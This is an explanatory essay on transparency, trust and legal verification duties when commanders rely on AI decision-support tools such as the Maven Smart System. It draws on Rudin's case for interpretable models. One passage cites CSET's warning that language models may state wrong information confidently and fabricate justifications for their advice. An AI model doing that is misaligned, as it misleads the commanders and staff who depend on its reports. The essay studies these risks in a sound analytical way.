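# Transparency and trust in AI-supported command decisions: why a commander needs to know a model's sources and constraints

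## AI advice in a headquarters and what it means to trust it

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers predictions, rankings or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. In a military headquarters, it helps the staff, who gather intelligence, draft plans and manage supplies for the commander, who gives the orders and answers for the results. Such software dates from the 1970s but has since come to include artificial intelligence (AI), and part of what a commander reads about the enemy now comes from models that nobody in the headquarters built. Commanders have always acted on reports they could not check in person, but they could ask a scout how he knew something and had some idea how often he had been right. It is harder to find out how a model reached its conclusion and how reliable it has been, and much of the debate about transparency and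 trust in military AI concerns how to do so.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) lists a wide range of uses for these systems, including identifying enemy forces and their weak points, plotting information on maps, judging how likely a scenario is, allocating resources and calculating a weapon's effects. Older systems follow rules written by a programmer. One of the paper's examples is a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from figures such as fuel and speed. The same figures always give the same answer, so an officer can repeat the calculation. Newer systems extract patterns from large volumes of data, and it is often hard to follow how they get from input to output. The paper also questions the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps, and argues that in some uses the software reduces the human's role.

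### Recognition, forecasting and text generation

"AI" covers too many kinds of system for a commander to trust or distrust it as a whole. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the systems that militaries use or may soon use and concludes that a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. For a staff, the useful distinctions between systems are how they fail and how anyone would find out.

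Recognition systems identify what is in a current image or radio signal. A developer collects examples, people label them ("tank", "lorry", "launcher"), and a training procedure adjusts the model until its labels mostly match theirs. Given a new drone picture, the model marks the places that resemble the labelled examples and gives each mark a score. It may mark a lorry as a launcher, or miss a launcher under a net. An analyst can catch the false mark fairly easily by looking at the picture, and a second drone pass may settle any doubt. The missed launcher is much harder to catch because nothing appears on the screen. Somebody would have to search the imagery unaided, and the staff uses the tool because it has no time for that. Some objects are also harder to confirm by looking. A tank has a recognisable shape, but a command post is any building the enemy commands from, and that use may show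 only indirectly, in aerials, parked vehicles or radio traffic.

CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, separates forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts about people. A model of a shell's flight can be very accurate because physics governs where the shell will land. CSET finds that forecasts of what an enemy brigade will do tomorrow lack both accurate models and directly observed data, and it holds that some uncertainty will remain however good the software becomes. Part of the problem is a shortage of examples. Balis and O'Neill (2022) point out in *Trust in AI* that civilian systems can learn constantly from everyday life, while armed forces meet their adversaries only occasionally.

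The staff cannot check a forecast of enemy action when they receive it. They can wait to see what happens, but by then it may be too late to act, and one outcome proves little. If a model gives a 70% chance of an attack on the northern bridge and no attack comes, the forecast may still have been sound. The commander's response also makes the outcome harder to interpret, because an enemy who sees the bridge reinforced may go elsewhere for that reason. Judging such forecasts fairly requires many comparable cases, which are rare in war.

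Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. In a headquarters, they can summarise reports, draft briefings, answer questions in plain English and propose courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to its commander. CSET warns that they may present incorrect information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

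How hard it is to check AI advice depends on the error. If a summary puts an enemy battalion in the wrong village, an officer with the original report can spot the mistake in a minute. If the summary leaves out the one report that contradicted the others, the officer has to read all of them to notice, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A proposed course of action has no correct version to compare it with. Staff can check its fuel and timings with arithmetic, but they have to test the rest through argument and wargaming.

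### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the best-documented system now in use, combines several of these functions on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first by sorting drone footage. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a map-based interface that combines drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

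Vision models find possible targets in a live feed and put a yellow box around each. A user can select a box and compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effect. Staffs used to do this across eight or nine systems, and people moved detections from one to the next.

Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. CSIS cites Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping agency, as saying that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models, find patterns in them over time and help analysts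 interpret an adversary's intent. One product then combines recognition, text generation and something close to forecasting. If a vision model misidentifies an object in an image, the error may reach the commander as a clause in a well-written paragraph, several steps removed from the image.

The language model behind a tool may also change while the interface stays the same. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on Claude's use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The label requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic has challenged it in court. A staff that had learned what errors Claude tends to make would have to learn this again for the model that replaced it.

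Maven's users include the Joint Staff, the regional commands, intelligence agencies and NATO allies. Their number rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an October 2026 licence opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. Maven is still one system among many. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, puts the Defense Department's AI uses at 378 as of February 2026.

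The growth in users came with the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Harper quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, on 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or roughly one every four minutes. In Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Palantir says that people select and approve the targets and the software makes no lethal decisions. Klare cites critics who fear that approval will become a formality at such a pace. They point to the strike on a girls' school in Minab, although it is unclear whether AI had any part in it.

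These figures all measure speed and volume, as does a prewar result that CSIS takes from an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. The assessment found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but counts of strikes or staff cannot establish that because they don't show how many of Maven's identifications were correct. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. However, a rise in deaths after a system is introduced does not prove that the system caused it. The public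 record does not establish how accurate Maven is in combat.

### Data, error rates and black boxes

Every output of a learning system depends on two sets of data. **Training data** are the examples the model learned from before deployment. **Input data** are the information it receives for a particular prediction, such as this morning's drone footage or last night's intercepts. Either can be faulty while the other is sound. A well-trained model can still give a wrong answer if the photograph it receives is out of date, and a recent photograph does little to help if the model was trained on another army's vehicles.

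Testers describe the errors of a recognition system with two numbers. The **hit rate** is the share of real targets that the system marks, and the **false-alarm rate** is the share of everything else that it marks by mistake. Suppose testers show a model 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a missile launcher. The model marks 180 of those 200, a hit rate of 90%, and 40 of the 800 images without a launcher, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the staff lowers the score an image needs to be marked, the model will generally find more of the launchers but also raise more false alarms. A commander can't judge a model if the supplier quotes only its hit rate, because a model that marked every image would have a hit rate of 100%.

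A model's error rate measures how often it is wrong, but not how it reached an answer. An **interpretable model** is simple enough for a person to follow every step from input to output. One example is a table that gives a building two points for a large aerial and three for military vehicles outside, then marks any building that scores more than four. A person cannot follow those steps in a **black-box model**, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The neural networks behind image recognition and language models are too complex to follow because their outputs come from calculations over millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers can attach an explanation to such a model, but Balis and O'Neill caution that the explanation is a story about a decision and may be untrue even if it is compelling.

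Transparency and explainability are separate ideas because secrecy and complexity call for different remedies. Transparency concerns what the people behind a system disclose, including its training data, test results and known faults. Explainability concerns what a person can understand about how the system reaches an output. A supplier could publish every number in a neural network without helping readers understand why it marked a particular building. It is also possible for a supplier to keep secret a points table that any sergeant could easily understand.

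### Trust as an attitude, trustworthiness as a property

Trust is the attitude of a person who relies on a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. Balis and O'Neill, writing for the British defence institute RUSI, treat trust in AI as a set of positive expectations about how it will behave, with no assumption about its motives. Some scholars reject the word altogether, arguing that trust between people includes a belief in the other's goodwill and that software has no will. A commander need not settle that dispute, because the practical danger is trusting a system more or less than it deserves. An officer may trust a poor system because its display is clear and its last three marks happened to be right, or distrust a good one after a single embarrassing mistake.

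**Automation bias** is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. CSET counts it among the human weaknesses that decision-support systems can worsen, especially under stress. **Algorithm aversion** is the opposite error of rejecting such advice more than is warranted. People who discuss targeting worry about it less, though a commander who ignores a correct warning of an ambush can lose as many lives as one who believes a false report. Balis and O'Neill say more generally that trusting too little may be as risky as trusting too much.

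**Appropriate reliance** means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is hard because nobody knows for certain at the moment of decision which advice is wrong. But a staff can know the conditions under which the system tends to fail, and whether those conditions hold today. Better software can provide only part of what appropriate reliance requires. Balis and O'Neill argue that trust also depends on training, how a headquarters organises its decisions and what it uses the tool for.

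### A building marked "82% confidence"

In an invented case, an army division is preparing to advance on a town. Its staff uses a tool that combines drone and satellite images with intercepted radio signals and marks buildings of military interest. One evening the tool draws a box around a two-storey building on the edge of the town and labels it "enemy command post, 82% confidence".

Destroying a command post just before the attack could throw the defence into disorder and save many of the division's soldiers. If the building is a clinic, or if the enemy staff moved out two days ago, a strike may kill people for nothing, and the commander will answer for it. The commander can order the strike, send a drone to look again or leave the building alone.

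On the screen the 82% looks like a fact about the building. It is the output of a model, and what it is worth depends on matters that the screen does not show. The commander should be able to get an answer to each of these questions, from the staff or through the staff from the supplier:

- What kind of model produced the label, and would a simpler one, which the staff could follow, have done as well?
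- What examples did the model learn from, who labelled them, and did they include this enemy's command posts in towns like this one?
- Where has anyone tested the tool, what were its hit rate and false-alarm rate there, and what uses have its makers or the higher command ruled out?
- Which images and intercepts went into this prediction, how old are they, and could the enemy have staged or altered any of them?
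- Why this building? If the tool offers reasons, are they what actually produced the label?
- What does the 82% measure? Of the earlier buildings with about that score, how many turned out to be command posts?
- How many buildings did the tool examine before it marked this one, and how many of them are likely to be command posts at all?
- Is there any evidence for the label that did not pass through the same tool?
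- Did the analyst who confirmed the mark have the time and the standing to reject it, and how often does that analyst reject one?

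## Deciding what the commander must know and what the staff can know

No commander could answer all of those questions in one evening, and only the supplier can answer some of them. The commander is still responsible for the strike. In its report on military AI, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that only people can judge whether a target is lawful, and that they cannot transfer responsibility for that judgment to a computer program. A commander who approves the strike because the label reads 82% has no grounds for that judgment beyond the number. The commander therefore needs to know more than the number. The harder question is how much the commander must know personally and how much others can know on the commander's behalf.

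### The duty to verify a target

The main legal rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and is not civilian or specially protected. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the rule likely to be part of customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty, and likely to cover civil wars as well as wars between states.

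The word "feasible" limits the duty. Wolf explains that lawyers usually take it to mean practicable in light of both humanitarian and military considerations. On this reading, a commander must take a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra risk to troops or a lower chance of hitting the target. A second drone flight over the marked building might take half an hour. If the division does not attack until morning, the delay does little harm and the flight is feasible. If officers in the building are already directing fire onto the division, soldiers may die during that half hour, and the commander may have to decide with less information.

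Wolf argues that the duty to verify a target begins long before an officer looks at it for approval, because a mistake at any stage can put civilians under attack. A force first decides which class of people or objects it may lawfully attack, such as enemy command posts. It then chooses a method for sorting objects into that class, perhaps an AI tool or a team of analysts, and the features that will identify members of the class. The force can then classify a particular building, but it still has to find the right building when it attacks. A careless decision at one stage can undo careful work at another. In one of Wolf's examples, a staff correctly establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its aircraft to bomb from so high that they hit a similar-looking civilian factory.

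Wolf applies the scheme to Lavender, a system that, according to a 2024 investigation by *+972 Magazine*, rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People above a chosen threshold became proposed targets, and an operator reportedly checked only that the person was male. The report's accuracy is disputed. Israel has argued that its wider targeting process verifies targets as it would without AI, and Wolf does not assume that the system worked as the magazine described. If it did, the operator could catch hardly any of its errors, and whoever set the threshold had far more influence over how many civilians ended up on the list.

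The marked building raises the same problem. If the tool relies on indirect signs such as radio traffic, it may also mark a clinic that has an ambulance radio. An officer can allow for this only if somebody has told the headquarters which signs the tool uses. Dorsey and Bo (2025) make a related point in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, arguing from reports of Israel's use of AI since October 2023 that such tools increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets, and that this may leave people with little meaningful role in legally significant decisions.

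Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In its 2003 judgment on the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This standard protects a commander who acted carefully on a report that turned out to be false, but gives much less protection to one who did not seek information. In a passage Wolf quotes, a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the tribunal's prosecutor wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information on potential targets, and direct forces to use available technical means to identify them properly.

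That passage suggests that a reasonable commander can rely on experts when using AI advice, as commanders do with engineers and doctors, but has to make sure beforehand that the experts exist and have the information they need. Few people would blame a commander for being unable to explain how a neural network calculates a score. A strike on a building in a town would be much harder to defend if nobody in the headquarters had asked whether the tool worked in towns.

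In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) describes a dilemma about what commanders should answer for. Holding them responsible for everything they should have known may lead them to refuse systems they cannot fully understand. But if they answer only for what they can know, people could use a machine's opacity to excuse a human failure. One way out is to hold commanders accountable for the arrangements they made, such as whom they appointed to know the system and what they required those people to report.

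### What military policy requires

Military policies also call for understanding, though in general terms. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "relevant personnel" to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its methods of operation (quoted in Wood, 2026). The wording comes from the "traceable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. That principle also calls for auditable data sources and methods. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood notes that the directive does not explore how people are to gain this understanding.

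Allied policies use similar language. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI include "explainability and traceability", and the UK Ministry of Defence lists "understanding" among the ethical principles behind JSP 936, its 2024 rulebook on dependable AI. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, calls on endorsing states to train people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations. This provision is the most useful of these for a headquarters because it specifies who needs the training, whereas "relevant personnel" could mean an analyst, a general or a software engineer, each of whom would need a different kind of understanding.

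Rosen and Anderson-Samways also point out, in their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, that Directive 3000.09 covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks plans. They treat the directive as the Pentagon's current policy on lethal autonomy. They argue that decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because people assume that human judgment is safe as long as a human makes the final decision. They call this assumption flawed because the system has already shaped the choice. For example, an officer who receives three ranked plans may never think of a fourth.

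The memo proposes extending the directive. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named individual to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, human review of every such target at each stage, and records for auditing the output. They also want training for operators, commanders and technical staff. Naming an accountable person would be easy, but that person would still need the information to make a judgment. Careful review would be harder. The Pentagon reported a pace of about one target every four minutes in the war with Iran, and reviewing each of those targets carefully would require either many more reviewers or a slower campaign.

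### Knowing enough to challenge an output

People disagree about what kind of understanding would satisfy these duties. The ICRC warns that machine learning makes it harder for users to tell how, and on what basis, a system produces its output. It recommends that users be able to "understand and challenge" an output, which means taking account of what the system can and cannot do in the circumstances, including its built-in assumptions and biases. This is less demanding than requiring every user to follow the model's calculation. Users also need time to deliberate, another source to check the output against and the freedom to disregard it. The ICRC considers a legal assessment that relies on one system's output alone unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information.

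An analyst using a recognition tool can meet much of this demand without knowing how the network weighted each part of the image. If the analyst knows that the tool relies on aerials and vehicles and does badly in towns, they can check whether the marked building might be something else, such as an ambulance depot, and whether an informant or a captured map also places a command post there.

A planning tool is harder to challenge. If it recommends crossing the river by the northern bridge, the staff needs to know whether the plan assumes that the bridge can carry tanks and whether the tool's data included the report of mines on the far bank. The ICRC observes that systems for more complex tasks contain more assumptions, which become harder to show to the user or test. One tool may also combine steps that several people used to carry out, so that the user can only accept or reject the result.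 In the old process, the engineer would have mentioned the bridge's weight limit. A staff that wants to keep that check has to get the tool's assumptions in writing and give each one to an officer competent to judge it.

### Handlers and opaque systems

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design systems and correct their faults. An engineer who learns why a model confused two vehicles can retrain it. A soldier in combat more urgently needs to know when the system is likely to go wrong. Forces have used radar-seeking missiles and automatic anti-missile guns for decades, and Wood argues that crews can use these weapons responsibly because crews learn in training when the weapons work and when they do not.

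In Wood's view, explanations can also do harm during operations. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, while a full one may take too long to read in combat. Explanations may also lead a headquarters to believe that any officer with general training can run any system, or become a formality to complete before deployment.

Wood proposes the combat dog and its handler as a better model. Nobody can see into the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will behave and when it may not. An animal psychologist may know more about dogs in general and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, Buddy, each with a different meaning. When Buddy knows food is nearby, the sniffing becomes faster and more frantic, but that description hardly helps a stranger who does not know how Buddy usually sniffs.

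In the 2026 paper, Wood develops the analogy into a method. Handlers should help train the system, know its training data, see its mistakes, try to trick it into making more, and stay involved when engineers repair or retrain it. Wood writes that familiarity matters and transparency is not the key, but a handler who knows the training data already knows much of what advocates of transparency want disclosed. Wood also accepts that explanations may help a handler who is familiar with the system, but warns that they may create a false sense of security.

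Wood acknowledges that networked software, unlike a dog, can repeat one error across many machines. Handlers also have to look for different signs of failure, because a dog may fail from fear or frenzy, and software from bad data, a programming error or enemy interference. Attachment to a machine is another danger. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

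Wood's main historical example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew mistook the plane for a fighter. All 290 people aboard the airliner died. Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units, not to a lack of understanding of how the system worked. The case is good evidence that crews need practice with their systems and with each other. But if opacity did not cause this disaster, the case cannot show that explanations would be useless when opacity is the cause.

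The handler approach suits a recognition tool. Analysts who use one every day see hundreds of its marks and can compare many of them with later imagery. They may learn, for example, that the tool mistakes farm machinery under tarpaulins for missile launchers. They will learn much less from daily use about the launchers it misses.

Users of a planning tool have far less experience to learn from, because a division may carry out only a handful of the tool's plans in a campaign and nobody sees how the rejected ones would have turned out. Staff can discover some of its tendencies by running it on old exercises, and might find that it underestimates river-crossing times or changes its plan when someone rewords the request. However, officers usually cannot attend the training of a language model that a company built for the general market, and much of what they had learned would no longer apply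 if the model changed. In a system as widely used as Maven, any handlers would have to be a small group of specialists on whom the other users rely.

### Judging a planning tool by its fit

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) treats recognition and planning as separate problems. Trust in a classifier, a model that sorts objects into types, can rest on its record. If it labels something a tank, operators can in principle find out whether it was one and retrain the model if it was not. Plans can't be checked this way, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Locating the enemy's tanks is a puzzle, which has a right answer that more data can help to find, while the enemy commander's intentions are a mystery, which has no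 such answer.

For mysteries, Pfaff would judge "fit", meaning how well the people, software and data work together in the conditions they face. In the monograph's example, a model flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too far apart for a defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. Soldiers in the operations centre suggest the formation may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable such as air defences. They look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea, and the model updates its assessment as evidence arrives. Philosophers call this abduction, which means reasoning from a surprising fact to the most plausible explanation.

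Pfaff proposes three measures of fit. Representational fit is how well the system presents the relevant facts, at the right level of detail and with its uncertainty visible. In the valley, this would depend partly on whether the soldiers could see that the vehicle positions were six hours old. Inferential fit is whether the explanations are plausible, consistent with what the staff already knows, suited to the context and useful for deciding what to do. To assess plausibility, the staff would list rival explanations and score how much of the evidence each one explains, ignores or contradicts. Output and adaptive fit is how well the system supports good, timely decisions and improves after feedback. If a search of the valley finds no air defences, for example, the staff and the model should give less weight to the air-defence explanation. The staff would score all three measures in each planning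 cycle and track changes.

This gives a staff better questions to ask about a plan than "how accurate is the model?". The staff cannot use it to certify a tool before use, and Pfaff accepts that nobody can fully determine fit before acting on the output. The scores also depend heavily on human judgment. Officers who are convinced that the enemy will defend the town may find a forecast plausible because it agrees with them. Pfaff warns of the same danger when trust is based on experience.

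Fit does not entirely replace reliability. Pfaff suggests judging how well a model detects anomalies by its F1 score, which combines the share of real anomalies it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Calculating that score requires a set of cases in which the right answer is known.

The "good enough" standard also causes a legal difficulty. Pfaff compares a successful military system to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. That standard may be sensible for judging a series of plans for seizing bridges, but a commander cannot apply it to the targets within a plan. Article 57 applies to each attack, and success in other attacks does not protect the people in a clinic on the target list.

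Most plans contain claims of both kinds. A tool may recommend attacking from the east because the enemy's reserve is south of the river and will arrive too late. A drone can check where the reserve is, and the staff can calculate how long the journey would take, but they can only argue about whether the enemy commander will send it. The staff should separate these claims before judging the plan, since a strong case for one can make the others look better supported than they are.

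### Who should know what

Much of the disagreement over explanation is about who needs it. In Wood's account, engineers need to know why a model fails and its handlers need to know when it fails, while the ICRC is concerned with the person who has to decide whether to use force. A headquarters can divide this knowledge among different people, as long as someone holds each part and passes on what matters. The table divides the work for the marked building and for a plan of attack on the same town. The technical adviser acts as Wood's handler, a specialist who has worked with the tool long enough to know how it tends to behave.

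| Who | For the marked building | For the proposed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | What the model learned from, how it performed in tests, its known faults and what changed in the latest version | Which model and version wrote the plan, what sources it can reach and its known faults |
| Technical adviser | Whether the tests resemble this town, what the 82% measures and how the tool has behaved in this division | How the plan changes when the staff alters the inputs or wording, and what errors the tool made in exercises |
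| Staff | The age and origin of the images and intercepts, any evidence from outside the tool and who else uses the building | The assumptions in the plan, the reports it leaves out, its fuel and timings, and how the enemy could respond |
| Commander | What the tool does badly, how strong the independent evidence is, what remains unknown and what it would cost to wait | Which assumption the plan depends on, what would show it to be false and what the alternative is |

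Suppose the supplier's test report shows that the tool was tested mainly in open country. The technical adviser has read the report and remembers the tool marking two schools with radio masts in the last exercise. An intelligence officer finds that the newest image is nineteen hours old and that the intercepted signals could have come from anywhere in the street. The commander needs to hear only that the tool is weak in towns, that the evidence is nearly a day old, that no source other than the tool places a command post in that building, and that a drone could be overhead in thirty minutes. The commander can decide on that basis and defend the decision afterwards.

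The arrangement fails if the warning does not reach the commander. If a duty officer copies the label into a briefing but leaves out the adviser's doubts, the commander does not learn of a weakness that the headquarters knew about. To prevent this, the commander can order in advance that every AI-generated target be submitted with the date of the evidence, the independent support for it and the adviser's view. Someone also has to obtain the supplier's information before the operation, since the staff is unlikely to get a test report at short notice.

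Some suppliers will refuse to disclose their training data or test results. The adviser can partly make up for this by testing the tool on local images whose contents the staff already knows. If there is no time for that, the commander should at least hear that nobody in the headquarters knows how often the tool is wrong. In that case, the tool's label is a good reason to send the drone but not enough to justify a strike.

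## Choosing between a simple model and a complex one

The first question on the commander's list was whether a simpler model that the staff could follow would have done as well as the one that marked the building. An army has to answer this when it buys or builds the tool, because a headquarters cannot change models during an operation. The answer depends mainly on what data the model uses and how much less accurate, if at all, the simpler version is.

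### How simple models reach an output

A points score adds up fixed points for each feature of a case, like the earlier table for aerials and vehicles. A fuller invented version might have four items:

| Feature of the building | Points |
|---|---|
| Large aerial on the roof | 2 |
| Military vehicles outside | 3 |
| Frequent radio transmissions | 2 |
| Civilians coming and going | −3 |

The threshold is still more than four points. Suppose the two-storey building on the edge of town has the aerial, the vehicles and the transmissions, and nobody has seen civilians there, so it scores seven. An officer can check the sum in seconds and work out what would change the result. Without the aerial, or without the transmissions, the building would still score five and keep its label. Without the vehicles, it would score four and lose it. The label therefore depends on the vehicles, and a drone should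 look for those first.

The officer can also see what the score leaves out. It has no item for the date of the imagery, so vehicles photographed nineteen hours ago get the same three points as those photographed ten minutes ago. It treats "no civilians seen" as "no civilians", even if every picture was taken in the middle of the night. It also partly counts the same evidence twice, since a clinic with an ambulance radio would get two points for the aerial and two more for the transmissions. Wood gives the example of a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but ignores civilians nearby. With a points score, the officer could see that there was no item for civilians.

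A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. The first question in a tree for identifying command posts might be whether there are military vehicles outside a building. If there are none, the tree leaves the building unmarked. If there are some, the next question is about radio transmissions, and so on until the tree reaches a label. A tree can make one feature matter only in combination with another, which a plain points score cannot do.

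A linear model multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used one to estimate apartment prices in New York. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, that gives $840,000. A points score is a linear model with small whole numbers as weights.

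A deep network also multiplies and adds, but in many layers. The first layer takes the brightness of every pixel in an image, computes many weighted sums and puts each through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer does the same with those results. Anyone with the weights could repeat the arithmetic, given enough time, but would learn little from it because the intermediate results have no labels such as "aerial" or "lorry". An officer who doubts the output therefore can't pick out a line of the calculation to dispute. A large language model runs a calculation of this kind for each fragment of text it produces.

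### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of black boxes that they explain afterwards.

Rudin finds that deep networks and other complex methods often do no better than simple ones on structured data that has been prepared well. Structured data, her main subject, means tables in which each column has a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. She criticises a chart that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published in 2016 to launch its programme on explainable AI. The chart shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, but its axes have no units and it is not based on data.

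Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes can mislead. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. A simpler explanation may also predict the model's outputs well but give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the approximation could depend on race even if COMPAS did not.

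Rudin also objects that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who could see the formula would know to allow for the omission, as an officer with the points score would know to allow for old imagery. Her other objection is that COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake, compared with about 4% of forms for a four-item score.

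Rudin presents a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. This weakens the case for using COMPAS but provides little evidence about deep networks. Human experts designed COMPAS, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

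A project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid is better evidence for Rudin's view. The algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading its models to find mistakes in the data and then correcting them. This process produced the team's most accurate models, which were simple.

Good simple models take work to build. An algorithm can search for one by minimising

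share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule corrects at least 1% of the cases. The search is hard for a computer because the number of possible rule lists is enormous, and older methods that take shortcuts may produce 200 conditions where five would do. Nobody can follow a tree of that size in practice. Rudin accepts the extra cost because a flawed model costs more when the stakes are high. She says she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience is in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, where nobody camouflages the data.

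### The Rashomon set

Rudin's technical reason for expecting good simple models to exist begins with an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. He noticed that many different models often describe the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that come close to the best. *Can we Agree?* (2023) writes it as

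R = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

Here F is the range of models under consideration, L measures a model's error, f* is the best model and ε is the extra error that the user will tolerate. If the best model misclassifies 8% of cases and the user will tolerate one percentage point more, the set includes every model with an error of 9% or less.

The larger the set of good models, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains this geometrically. Each possible model is a point on a map, models that make similar predictions are close together, and every point is assumed to lie within a kilometre of a simple model. If the region of good models has room for four separate circles with a radius of one kilometre, it contains at least four simple models, one in each circle. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*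 (2019) shows that assumptions of this kind make it possible to prove that the set contains simple models before anyone has found them.

The argument is weaker where chance plays little part. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) cautions that the Rashomon effect may not exist to the same extent for problems without noise (random variation in the outcomes). Whether an enemy brigade attacks tomorrow depends on many things that no sensor records, so quite different models may forecast it about equally well. A sharp photograph of a tank contains nearly everything needed to identify it, so a complex model that does better on such photographs may really be better.

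The Rashomon effect also limits what a staff can learn from reading a simple model. Two scores might do equally well in tests even though one relies on aerials and the other on vehicle tracks. Reading either score shows how it works but doesn't prove that its features are the ones that matter. If the two disagree about a building, the staff has good reason to look at it again.

### How large the accuracy gap is

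Evidence from tabular data mostly supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard collection of datasets. The remaining gap could still matter in targeting, and recent work measures it more closely.

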